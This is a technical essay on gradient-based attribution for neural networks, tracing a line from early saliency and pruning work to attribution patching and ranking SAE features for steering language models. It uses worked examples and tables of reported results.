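In another experiment, closer to today's feature ranking, Baehrens and colleagues had already used gradients to rank inputs with a known meaning. They trained a classifier to predict, from counts of 142 molecular substructures, whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA. They then computed the gradient for each of 4,512 test compounds and ranked the substructures by their average signed gradient. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to cause mutations came near the top, while the tenth was 81st. Five substructures known to counteract them had an average rank of 138.

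Similar methods for neural networks are older still. In *NeuralSens*, Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020) trace the use of partial derivatives for this purpose to several papers from the 1990s, some of which used them to find inputs that a network didn't need. In *Neural Nets Tell Why* (1991), Klimasauskas explained single decisions by nudging each input up and down and measuring the change in the output. In one example, a network rejects a credit application because its output is 0.3 and approval requires 0.5. Raising the applicant's income by 10% lifts the output to 0.6, while cutting expenses by 10% lifts it only to 0.4. Klimasauskas asks which input would have to change least to reverse the decision, which is nearly how Simonyan and colleagues later interpreted saliency. But nudging requires two forward passes per input, so it would be far slower than backpropagation for an image with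 many thousands of pixels.

Mørch, Kjems and colleagues had already used the name "saliency map" for neural networks, with a different meaning, in *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps* (1995). They defined an input's saliency as the change in the network's training error after removing that input. They trained a network on 64 brain scans to predict how often people were moving their eyes, and the most salient region included the visual cortex. A first-order Taylor estimate of the saliencies looked almost identical to the values they got by removing each of 34,863 points in the scans without retraining the network. Their method produces one map for the whole training set, while the 2013 method produces one for each image.

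The closest early relative of the feature ranking comes from the late 1980s. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, wanted to shrink networks by removing the least useful units, including hidden ones. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. To avoid testing every unit, they imagined multiplying each unit's activity *o_i* by a factor *α_i*, where 1 leaves the unit alone and 0 removes it. The derivative with respect to that factor gives an estimate of the relevance:

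$$E_{\text{without}} - E_{\text{with}} \approx -\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\right|_{\alpha_i = 1} = -\,o_i\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial o_i}$$

The last step follows from the chain rule and gives gradient times activation with the sign reversed, because here a useful unit lowers the target quantity. Mozer and Smolensky averaged this estimate over time, removed the unit with the lowest value and trained the network again.

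They also found that the choice of target quantity matters. In one small network, one hidden unit handled a rule that covered 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and another handled the single exception. With the absolute error, the estimated relevances were 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With the squared error, they were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranked the exception unit higher. The squared error has almost no gradient when the output is nearly correct, so the 15 well-learned cases contributed little to the estimates. A probe's probability similarly has almost no gradient when the probe is confident.

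### What the feature ranking takes from the saliency map

Like the 2013 method, Mueller and colleagues' procedure computes the gradient of a classifier's score with one backward pass per example and relies on a linear approximation around that example. The rest of the procedure differs.

| | Saliency map, 2013 | Feature ranking, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | Class score of an image classifier | Logit of a probe on a language model's final layer |
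| Gradient with respect to | Pixels | SAE features inside the model |
| Score | Size of the gradient | Gradient times activation, with its sign |
| What the score estimates | Effect of a small change | Effect of removing the feature |
| Averaged over | Ten versions of one image | Many different examples |
| Next step | Display the map or locate the object | Steer with the top feature |

These differences can change which feature ranks first. In the earlier example with three features, feature 1 scored highest under gradient times activation. Averaging the absolute values of the gradients, as a saliency ranking would, gives all three features a score of 1, including feature 3, which only lowers the logit.

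In 2013, long before SAE features, backpropagation computed gradients for the classifier's internal layers to get the gradients for the pixels, but the saliency maps show only the pixel gradients.

Simonyan and colleagues also didn't change the salient pixels to check whether the score changed as expected from the gradient. Their other technique, which repeatedly adjusts an image to raise a class score, was the closest they came to steering, but it starts from a blank image and doesn't test the maps. Zeiler and Fergus did intervene on real images by covering one part at a time with a gray square. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead.

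## Why multiply the gradient by the activation?

The 2013 saliency map used the gradient alone, which measures sensitivity, not contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments. A model predicts that after ten years each dollar in the first will be worth 1.05 dollars and each dollar in the second will be worth 10. The second has the larger gradient, so it is the better place for one more dollar. But if the investor has already put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the final total and the second contributes 10,000. Multiplying each gradient by the amount invested gives these contributions and reverses the ranking.

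Gradient times activation is not obviously the right score for choosing which features to steer. Researchers developed it mostly to estimate the effect of removing something. Choosing a feature to steer seems closer to estimating how the output would change if the feature's activation increased than to explaining the current output.

The exact effect of removing a feature is itself a product. Ancona and colleagues give the formula for a network's inputs, and the same formula holds for a feature:

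$$z(f_i) - z(0) = f_i \times \left(\text{average of } \frac{\partial z}{\partial f_i} \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } f_i\right)$$

Gradient times activation uses the gradient at the current activation in place of the average gradient. In example A of the earlier three-feature case, feature 1's gradient is 2 at its current activation but averages only 1.5 between zero and that activation, so its score was too high.

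### Units and inactive features

The scale of a feature's activation is partly arbitrary. Doubling a feature's activations and halving its decoder direction leaves the SAE's reconstruction and the model's output unchanged. But it halves the gradient, because one unit of activation now moves the reconstruction half as far. A feature with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.5 becomes one with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.25, and the product is 1 in both cases.

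Changing the units of the SAE's feature activations can therefore change a ranking by gradient, but not a ranking by gradient times activation. Giving every decoder direction the same length would standardize the units. The gradient would then measure the effect of moving the activation vector the same small distance along each direction.

The product of gradient and activation is always zero for an inactive feature. That zero is right for ablation, but it doesn't indicate what switching the feature on would do.

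### From saliency to contribution

An early form of the product appeared in work on text about a year after the saliency map. In *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) trained a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then looked for the sentences that mattered most. The network represents each word as a learned vector, so backpropagation returns a derivative for each entry of the vector rather than a single number for the word.

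To get a single number for each word, they treated the word as a switch, set to 1, that adds the word's vector to the input. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the switch is the dot product of the gradient and the word's vector. This is already gradient times input, because multiplying by the switch's value of 1 changes nothing. They scored whole sentences the same way. The gradient for an SAE feature is also a dot product, with the decoder direction in place of the word's vector.

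Like Simonyan and colleagues, Denil and colleagues still interpreted the score as a measure of sensitivity. To test the selected sentences, they trained a separate classifier on full reviews and gave it shortened ones. It correctly classified 83.0% of the full reviews, 82.8% of reviews cut to the top-ranked fifth of their sentences, and 73.2% of reviews cut to a random fifth. The selected sentences were clearly informative, but the test didn't include a ranking by gradient size alone, so it can't show whether the product ranks sentences better.

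Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Not Just A Black Box* that multiplying a saliency map by the input improves the map substantially, and that the product is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. They used the product mainly as a comparison for their own method, DeepLIFT, which replaces gradients with differences from a reference input.

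Their evidence for the improvement on images was a set of example maps, which can look better simply because multiplying by the image adds the image's own edges. Ancona and colleagues note that nobody knew how much of the added sharpness came from those edges. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, saw a related effect with handwritten digits. The black background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is, and the map shows a crisp digit. When they added random noise to the images, the product maps became much worse, while the plain gradient maps stayed fairly stable.

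### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The product also matches the result of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that doesn't appear to use gradients. The method, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues published in 2015, starts with the network's output score and divides it among the units in the layer below. Each unit receives a share in proportion to what it added to the total, or a negative share if it subtracted from it. The method repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input.

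For example, suppose a ReLU unit receives inputs of 2 and 1 through weights of 3 and −1. Its output is 6 − 1 = 5, and the network doubles this to get a score of 10. The first input contributed 6/5 of the unit's total and the second −1/5, so their relevances, which are the same shares of the score, are 12 and −2. The gradients of the score with respect to the two inputs are 6 and −2, and multiplying these gradients by the inputs also gives 12 and −2.

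The general rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,w_{ij}}{a_j}\,R_j$$

where *a* is a unit's activation, *R* its relevance and *w_ij* the weight from unit *i* to unit *j* in the layer above. The sum covers only active units. If *R_j* equals *a_j* times the gradient for unit *j*, then *a_j* cancels. What remains is *a_i* times the sum of the weights multiplied by the gradients above, which is *a_i* times the gradient for unit *i*. The equality therefore passes from each layer to the one below.

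Shrikumar et al. and Kindermans et al. published proofs of the equality in 2016. It holds for networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs and steps that keep the largest of several values, as long as the constant terms receive their share of the relevance. Ancona et al. show that it fails for other nonlinearities, such as the sigmoid. It also fails for language models, because their attention layers multiply activations by each other. Dupre la Tour and Mossing accordingly list relevance propagation as a possible improvement on gradient times activation.

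### Pruning

Pruning used the product for a task closer to feature selection. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, wanted to make image classifiers smaller by removing feature maps, the outputs of individual filters, one at a time. One of their networks had 4,224 feature maps. Testing every remaining map before each removal would have been very slow, so they estimated the effect of setting each one to zero:

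$$\left|\frac{\partial C}{\partial h_i}\,h_i\right|$$

Here *C* is the training loss and *h_i* is the feature map. Mozer and Smolensky had used the same estimate, without the absolute value, for hidden units in the 1980s.

Training pushes the loss towards a minimum, where the gradients average about zero, so the signed products of gradient and activation largely cancel across examples. An earlier pruning method, Optimal Brain Damage (1990), therefore ignored this first-order term and used second derivatives. Molchanov and colleagues instead averaged the absolute values of the products, which measures how widely the products vary. They found this about 30 times faster to compute than their version of Optimal Brain Damage.

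A probe's logit doesn't have this problem, because the language model wasn't trained to minimize it. There is no particular reason to expect the logit's gradients to cancel, so Mueller and colleagues could average the signed products and still identify which features raise the logit.

Six years later, *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) used the same criterion to find circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task.

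### Attribution patching

In language models, the product became popular as a shortcut for activation patching, an experiment that compares two nearly identical prompts. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store ...", which a model should complete with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is "John". The target quantity is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the clean prompt, and measures how far the target quantity moves towards the clean answer.

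Each replacement requires its own forward pass. Attribution patching estimates all of them together:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial P}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

*P* is the target quantity and *a* is the activation. The method takes one forward pass for each prompt and one backward pass for the corrupted prompt. Nanda estimates that it would be about 30,000 times faster than real patching for testing every attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) in GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt. Nanda recommends exploring with it and then checking the best candidates with real patching.

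The formula multiplies the gradient by the difference between the activations on two prompts, so the other prompt provides the baseline. Anything with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, even if the model's output depends on it. For example, both prompts should be completed with a name, so a feature that represents "the next word is a name" would probably score close to zero, though it could score highly with a baseline of zero.

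Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, worked in the opposite direction from Nanda, taking the gradient on the clean prompt and estimating the effect of corrupting each connection between two parts of the model. This finds connections whose corruption would change the right answer, rather than activations that are enough to restore it. They kept the connections with the largest absolute scores and compared them with circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. On two of three tasks, this recovered the known circuits better than a slower method that actually patches the activations, although the scores matched the real effects only loosely.

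Syed and colleagues also point out that the KL divergence can't work as the target quantity. Some researchers use it to measure how far a modified model's predictions have moved from the original ones. Without any modification the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so every gradient is zero and so is every score. Molchanov and colleagues had a less extreme form of this problem with the training loss.

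Can Rager, one of the three authors, also worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which applied such scores to SAE features and is the source of Mueller and colleagues' calculation. Their citation of the 2013 paper is therefore accurate for the use of gradients, but the multiplication came later, from a different line of work. Dupre la Tour and Mossing credit Nanda, Marks and Syed for the formula and the saliency papers for the underlying idea.

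### Testing the product by ablation

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, tested the product on SAE features. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct passages and questions about them, and kept only the questions it answered correctly. For each question, they ranked the features at layer 9 either by average activation or by average gradient times activation, with the model's own answer as the target quantity. They set the top features to zero at every token.

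| Features set to zero | Answers still exactly right, ranked by activation | Answers still exactly right, ranked by gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| Top 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| Top 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |

The gradient adds information that the activation lacks. The experiment doesn't include a ranking by gradient alone, but such a ranking would have a weakness here because it could choose inactive features.

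Removal is the change that the product estimates, so this is a more favorable test than steering would be.

### What could cause an output and what did

According to Dupre la Tour and Mossing, a gradient finds the features that could most strongly cause a given completion, which makes it the better choice for steering towards that completion. They say attribution finds the features that did cause the completion, which must therefore also be active in the prompt.

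They still use attribution to pick features for steering experiments because they want to explain undesirable answers that a model has already given. For the same reason, they recommend computing attribution on text the model wrote itself. Mueller and colleagues instead use sentences generated from a set of grammar rules, so their scores estimate which features contribute to the probe's logit on a given sentence, not which features led the model to write it.

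If the gradient is better for steering, ranking features by gradient times activation may be a mistake, depending on how the researcher plans to change the features.

### Matching the score to the intervention

By the same linear estimate as before, changing a feature's activation from *f_i* to *v* changes the logit by about *g_i* (*v* − *f_i*), where *g_i* is the gradient. Each way of intervening has its own *v*, and so its own estimate:

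| Intervention | Estimated change in the logit | What the estimate compares the current activation with |
|---|---|---|
| Set the feature to zero | −*g_i f_i* | Zero, meaning the feature is absent |
| Add a fixed amount *s* | *g_i s* | The current activation plus *s*, so no fixed baseline |
| Set it to α times its maximum | *g_i* (α max *f_i* − *f_i*) | A multiple of the feature's highest activation |
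| Replace it with its mean | *g_i* (mean *f_i* − *f_i*) | The average over a chosen set of texts |

Gradient times activation is the first estimate with its sign reversed. If the researcher steers by adding the same amount to any feature they choose, the estimated effect doesn't depend on the current activation, so the gradient alone gives the right ranking as long as the linear estimate holds. This agrees with Dupre la Tour and Mossing's advice. But Mueller and colleagues use the third intervention, setting the feature to five times its maximum, so the feature's typical size also affects the ranking.

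The three-feature example shows the difference. Its logit is 2 ReLU(*f₁* + *f₂* − 1) − *f₃* − 0.5. The activations of *f₁*, *f₂* and *f₃* are 0.5, 0 and 1 in example B, and their highest values across examples A and B are 2, 0.5 and 1. The table gives the actual changes in the logit for example B, not linear estimates.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient times activation | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
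| Add 3 to the feature | +5 | +5 | −3 |
| Set it to five times its maximum | +18 | +4 | −4 |

Features 1 and 2 enter the formula only through their sum, so adding 3 to either one has the same effect. Feature 1's average score is four times as high only because its activation in example A is four times as high. This difference is misleading if steering adds a fixed amount to a feature, but useful if steering sets a feature to five times its maximum activation, because that rule raises feature 1 to 10 and feature 2 to only 2.5.

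Steering to a multiple of a feature's maximum activation also doesn't depend on the feature's units, just as gradient times activation doesn't. If we double a feature's activations and halve its decoder direction, its maximum doubles, so steering to five times the maximum adds the same vector as before. Adding 3 units would add a vector only half as long as before.

### A score for steering to a multiple of the maximum

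The match between gradient times activation and this steering rule is still only approximate. Averaging the third estimate over examples gives

$$\alpha\,(\max f_i)\,\bar{g}_i - s_i$$

where *ḡ_i* is the feature's average gradient and *s_i* is its average gradient times activation. The usual score appears with a minus sign, because a feature that is already active has less far to rise. For the three features, with α = 5, this gives 8, 2 and −4.5. The real average changes are 17, 4 and −4.5. The estimates for features 1 and 2 are too low because their gradients are zero in example B, but the order is correct. Computing this score doesn't require any extra backward passes, only the maximum activations, which the researcher needs for steering anyway.

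The two scores can rank features differently when one feature is rare and strong and another is common and weak. Suppose both have a gradient of 1 in every example. The rare feature has an activation of 10 in one example out of 100 and 0 in the rest, while the common one always has an activation of 1. Gradient times activation averages 0.1 for the rare feature and 1 for the common one, so the usual procedure picks the common feature. But by a linear estimate, setting each feature to five times its maximum would raise the logit by an average of 49.9 for the rare feature and 4 for the common one. That estimate may be far off for such a large change, but the usual score doesn't depend on the size of the change.

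In another experiment, Mueller and colleagues tried multipliers from 0.1 to 5. A multiplier below 1 lowers the feature wherever its activation is already above the new value. In example A, setting feature 1 to half its maximum reduces it from 2 to 1, and the logit falls by 2. The same multiplier would therefore strengthen the concept in some sentences and weaken it in others.

### Choosing a baseline

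Multiplying by the activation assumes that zero is a sensible point of comparison. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, make this assumption explicit and suggest choosing a baseline by deciding what to measure differences against. For images of handwritten digits, they use zero because it is the background color. For DNA sequences, their network represents each position with four numbers, one for each possible letter, and all four would be zero only if the position had no letter. They instead use the average letter frequencies or shuffled copies of the sequence as the baseline.

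Zero has a clear meaning for an SAE feature, since most features are inactive at most tokens. It works less well as a baseline for a feature that is active in nearly all text. Such a feature can score highly for the past tense because it supports the model's processing in general, even if it is equally active in the present tense. Using the feature's mean activation as the baseline instead, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing do, removes most of this shared contribution.

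The mean has to come from a broader set of texts than the examples being scored. Otherwise, any feature with a constant gradient scores zero, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. In the three-feature case, feature 3 has a gradient of −1 in both examples and activations of 0 in example A and 1 in example B. Replacing each activation with their mean, 0.5, changes the logit by −0.5 in A and +0.5 in B, which averages to zero. With a linear probe on the SAE's own layer, every gradient is constant, so every feature would score zero.

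## When does a gradient misjudge the effect of changing a feature?

Gradient times activation estimates the effect of setting a feature to zero by assuming that the slope at its current activation stays constant all the way to zero. The estimate goes wrong when the slope changes along the way. This happens for several reasons, and a fix for one often doesn't help with the others.

### Saturation

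Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input and one ReLU:

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output *y* rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times activation is also 0. But setting *x* to 0 would lower *y* by 1, so the estimate misses the entire effect.

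Suppose a past-tense feature's activation, *x*, is 2 in every past-tense sentence and 0 in all others. Its gradient times activation is zero in the past-tense sentences because the gradient is zero, and zero in the others because the activation is zero. Yet steering the feature to five times its maximum would raise *y* from 0 to 1 in every sentence that isn't already in the past tense. Saturation can therefore give a low score to a feature that steers well, especially one that is strongly active whenever its concept is present.

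### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to average the gradient along the whole path from a baseline to the actual input. For an input *x*, a baseline *x′* and a function *F*, the integrated gradient of entry *i* is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the baseline is 0 and the path runs through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 while α is below 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the true effect.

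Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the path. Each point takes one forward and one backward pass, and Sundararajan and colleagues put the usual number of points at 20 to 300. Gradient times activation needs only one forward and one backward pass in total.

Integrated gradients always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), a property called completeness. In example A of the three-feature case, the plain scores total 5, but zeroing all three features lowers the logit by only 3. On the straight path from zero to example A, the ReLU switches on at α = 0.4, so features 1 and 2 have a gradient of 2 for the remaining 60% of the path. The integrated gradients are 2.4 for feature 1, 0.6 for feature 2 and 0 for feature 3, which add up to 3.

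These numbers still differ from the effects of single ablations, which are 3 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2, because integrated gradients divide one joint change among all the features, while an ablation changes only one. If only one feature moves along the path, its integrated gradient equals its ablation effect. But two forward passes, one with the feature and one without, give the same number exactly, so integrated gradients save computation only when many features share a path.

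Completeness also limits how much the methods can differ. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for a smooth model, any attribution method with completeness and two other common properties equals gradient times input plus a remainder. The remainder is zero for a linear model.

### Noisy gradients

A gradient can also mislead when it changes sharply between nearly identical inputs. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built untrained ReLU networks with a single number as input and 200 units per layer, then computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Neighboring inputs had similar gradients in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input was almost useless for predicting the gradient at the next.

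They also proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2^*L*, where *L* is the number of layers between a unit and the output. For 13 layers, that is about 0.0001. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decline, and with suitable normalization the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√*L*.

Language models have skip connections because each layer adds its result to the residual stream. Their gradients are therefore probably much less noisy than those of the plain networks. The proofs also cover only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the noise to decrease during training.

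SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradient over *n* slightly perturbed copies of the input:

$$\bar{g}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla F(x + \epsilon_k)$$

Each *ε_k* is a small random vector, and the average takes *n* backward passes. Adding noise to every SAE feature activation would switch on thousands of features that never occur together, so it makes more sense to perturb the activation vector or only the active features.

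SmoothGrad does little about saturation. In the example at *x* = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves the input below 1 only about 2% of the time. The averaged gradient is then about 0.02 and the score about 0.05, while the true effect is 1.

### Saturated attention

Attention layers are a common source of saturation in language models. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and a softmax turns the results into weights that sum to 1. When only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid function of how well it matches the query.

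Suppose a token's match score is 6 on this sigmoid, where the weight is 0.9975 and the slope is about 0.0025. If a change to the key lowers the score by 8, the slope predicts that the weight will fall by 0.02. But the weight falls by 0.88, to 0.12, and the head now attends mostly to other tokens.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that this made attribution patching miss many important queries and keys in Pythia models. To fix it, they recompute the softmax exactly with the changed query or key, then multiply the change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

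The fix works because the softmax comes immediately after the component that changes. An SAE feature in the residual stream affects attention in many later layers, and each of those layers changes the input to the next. Recomputing only the first softmax would leave the later ones with the same problem.

### Cancellation between paths

A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that respond to it. When these effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

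Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. If the model in the example has 26 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 5, and the average is about 0.25, which is half the real effect but five times the plain estimate.

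In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three neurons whose effects the plain method had badly underestimated. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so its underestimation must have a different explanation, such as cancellation between two indirect paths.

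GradDrop requires one extra backward pass per layer, and Kramár and colleagues found that it helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation depends on the prompt. It also takes absolute values, which discards the sign that steering needs. Their combined method, AtP\*, uses both GradDrop and the attention fix.

### Layer normalization

Before each attention or MLP block, a language model rescales the activation vector to a standard size. An MLP block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Suppose the vector has length 100, and a feature's decoder direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to it. If steering adds *s* times that direction and the model then rescales the result to length 1, the component along the feature's direction is

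$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{100^2 + s^2}}$$

The slope at *s* = 0 is 0.01, so the linear estimate at *s* = 10 is 0.1, which is almost exact. At *s* = 100, the estimate is 1 but the real value is 0.71, and at *s* = 300, the estimate is 3 but the real value is 0.95. Further steering affects the later layers less as the feature comes to dominate the vector.

Kramár and colleagues repeat Nanda's advice to treat the length in the denominator as a constant during the backward pass. This advice suits patching between two prompts, because their activation vectors usually have similar lengths, but it doesn't help with strong steering, which makes the vector longer. In the example, a constant denominator gives *s*/100, the same straight line as before.

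### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) combines the constant denominator with similar rules for other parts of the model. Its method, relevance patching, replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation.

For smooth activation functions such as GELU, which is *x*Φ(*x*) with Φ(*x*) between 0 and 1, one rule treats Φ(*x*) as a constant, so the coefficient is the function's output divided by its input. This is the average slope between zero and *x*, which integrated gradients would also use for that one unit. Another rule splits the credit equally when the model multiplies two activations together. The method still takes only one backward pass.

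Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on 100 name prompts like Nanda's. They patched whole activation vectors and correlated the real effects with both estimates:

| Model | Residual stream, gradient | Residual stream, relevance | MLP output, gradient | MLP output, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.728 | 0.898 | 0.507 | 0.967 |
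| Gemma-2-2B | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

The gains were smaller for attention outputs, where the gradient's correlation was already 0.942 in Gemma-2-2B. The low correlations for the residual stream don't necessarily apply to SAE features, even though these features are part of it. Replacing a whole vector is a much bigger change than removing one feature, so it takes the model further from the point where the gradient is accurate.

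Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used relevance patching to find the SAE features behind subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, though they did not steer with them. Keeping only the selected features preserved about as much of the model's performance as keeping only those selected by integrated gradients with ten steps.

### Encoder thresholds

Some questions, such as how steering one feature changes the activations of features in a later layer, require a gradient through the SAE's encoder. Mueller and colleagues' procedure doesn't need this gradient.

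JumpReLU encoders, like those in Gemma Scope, set a feature's activation to zero unless its value exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the encoder's value for a feature is 1.9. The activation and its derivative are both zero, but raising the value by 0.2 would make the activation jump to 2.1. A Top-K encoder keeps only the *k* largest values, so a feature that narrowly misses the cut also has a derivative of zero, even though a small increase would switch it on.

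Integrated gradients don't fix this, because completeness requires a continuous function. If the threshold is 2 and the encoder's value rises from 0 to 3, the activation also goes from 0 to 3. But the activation's derivative is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so the integral is only 1 and misses the jump of 2 at the threshold.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing replace the encoder with a projection that has no such jumps, but the projection gives a nonzero value to a feature that is inactive in the SAE.

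### Large steering steps

Even a smooth function with an accurate gradient causes trouble if the step is large enough. Changing a feature's activation by *δ* changes the logit by approximately

$$g\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,\delta^2$$

where *g* is the gradient and *c* is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. The linear estimate includes only the first term. A step five times as long makes the first term 5 times as large and the second 25 times as large, so the relative error grows fivefold. Steering to five times a feature's maximum is therefore much harder to predict than ablation, and Guo, Li and Chen measured how the linear estimate breaks down at such steps.

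Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the second-order term, which accounts for curvature, to the estimate. This correction needs only the curvature along the direction of the change, so it avoids computing the full curvature matrix, which has an entry for every pair of numbers in the activation vector and is far too large to compute. A first backward pass gives the gradient, and a second differentiates the gradient's dot product with the change.

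The correction was tested on attention heads. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of effects. The multi-step version divides the change into five parts and recomputes both terms for each part.

| Model and task | First-order | Second-order | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
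| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |

In Pythia-410M, the single-step correction more than doubled the error because the changes were so large that the later terms of the Taylor expansion outweighed the second. Dividing the change into five steps fixed this. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, every method still had an error above 40%.

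The correction also misses saturation when the starting point is in a flat region. In the example with *y* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), the gradient and the curvature are both zero at *x* = 2, so the second-order estimate is still zero. The five-step version takes the slope at 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The slope is 1 at the last two points, so the estimated fall is 0.8, close to the true value of 1.

Most of the curvature comes from later layers. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the whole network with that of the changed neuron's own activation function. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with the neuron's. Using the neuron's own curvature as the correction gave errors above 750%. Correcting for only the first nonlinearity after a feature, as the attention fix does, is therefore not enough.

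One GPT-2 head that helps detect repeated names had the seventh-largest real effect, 0.765, but its first-order estimate of 0.174 ranked it 27th. The second-order estimate of 0.404 moved it up to 12th. The second-order term was 1.32 times the first-order estimate, and this high ratio correctly indicated a problem. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 on this ratio caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that bad.

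### Single SAE features are easier

Zhang and Wang also patched single SAE features in layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 50 of the name prompts. About 2,500 features per layer had a measurable effect. The first-order estimates correlated with the real effects at 0.9999 in layer 5 and 0.9996 in layer 9. The second-order correction reduced the average error by more than 80%, but the ranking had little room to improve.

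This is the most direct evidence here on features, and it suggests that the gradient is very accurate for changes of ordinary size. But a few features with large effects can dominate a correlation, so it is weaker evidence about the others. The changes also came from differences between two similar prompts, so the result doesn't extend to steering at five times the maximum.

For a single feature, Zhang and Wang's second-order correction takes more compute than measuring the steering effect exactly. The correction needs at least one additional backward pass for each feature, while steering with the feature and reading the probe's logit takes one forward pass.

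### Sharing one path among many components

A path-based method avoids this extra computation when all the components share the same path. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov's EAP-IG, for example, finds important connections in a model. It averages gradients while moving the model's input from one prompt to another, so each backward pass gives gradients for every connection.

Zhang and Wang compared it with plain attribution patching on MIB, a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods. One of its two measures keeps the connections with the highest signed scores and tracks how well the remaining circuit performs. This resembles looking for the feature that most raises a logit. Higher is better:

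| Model and task | Plain gradient | EAP-IG | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 |
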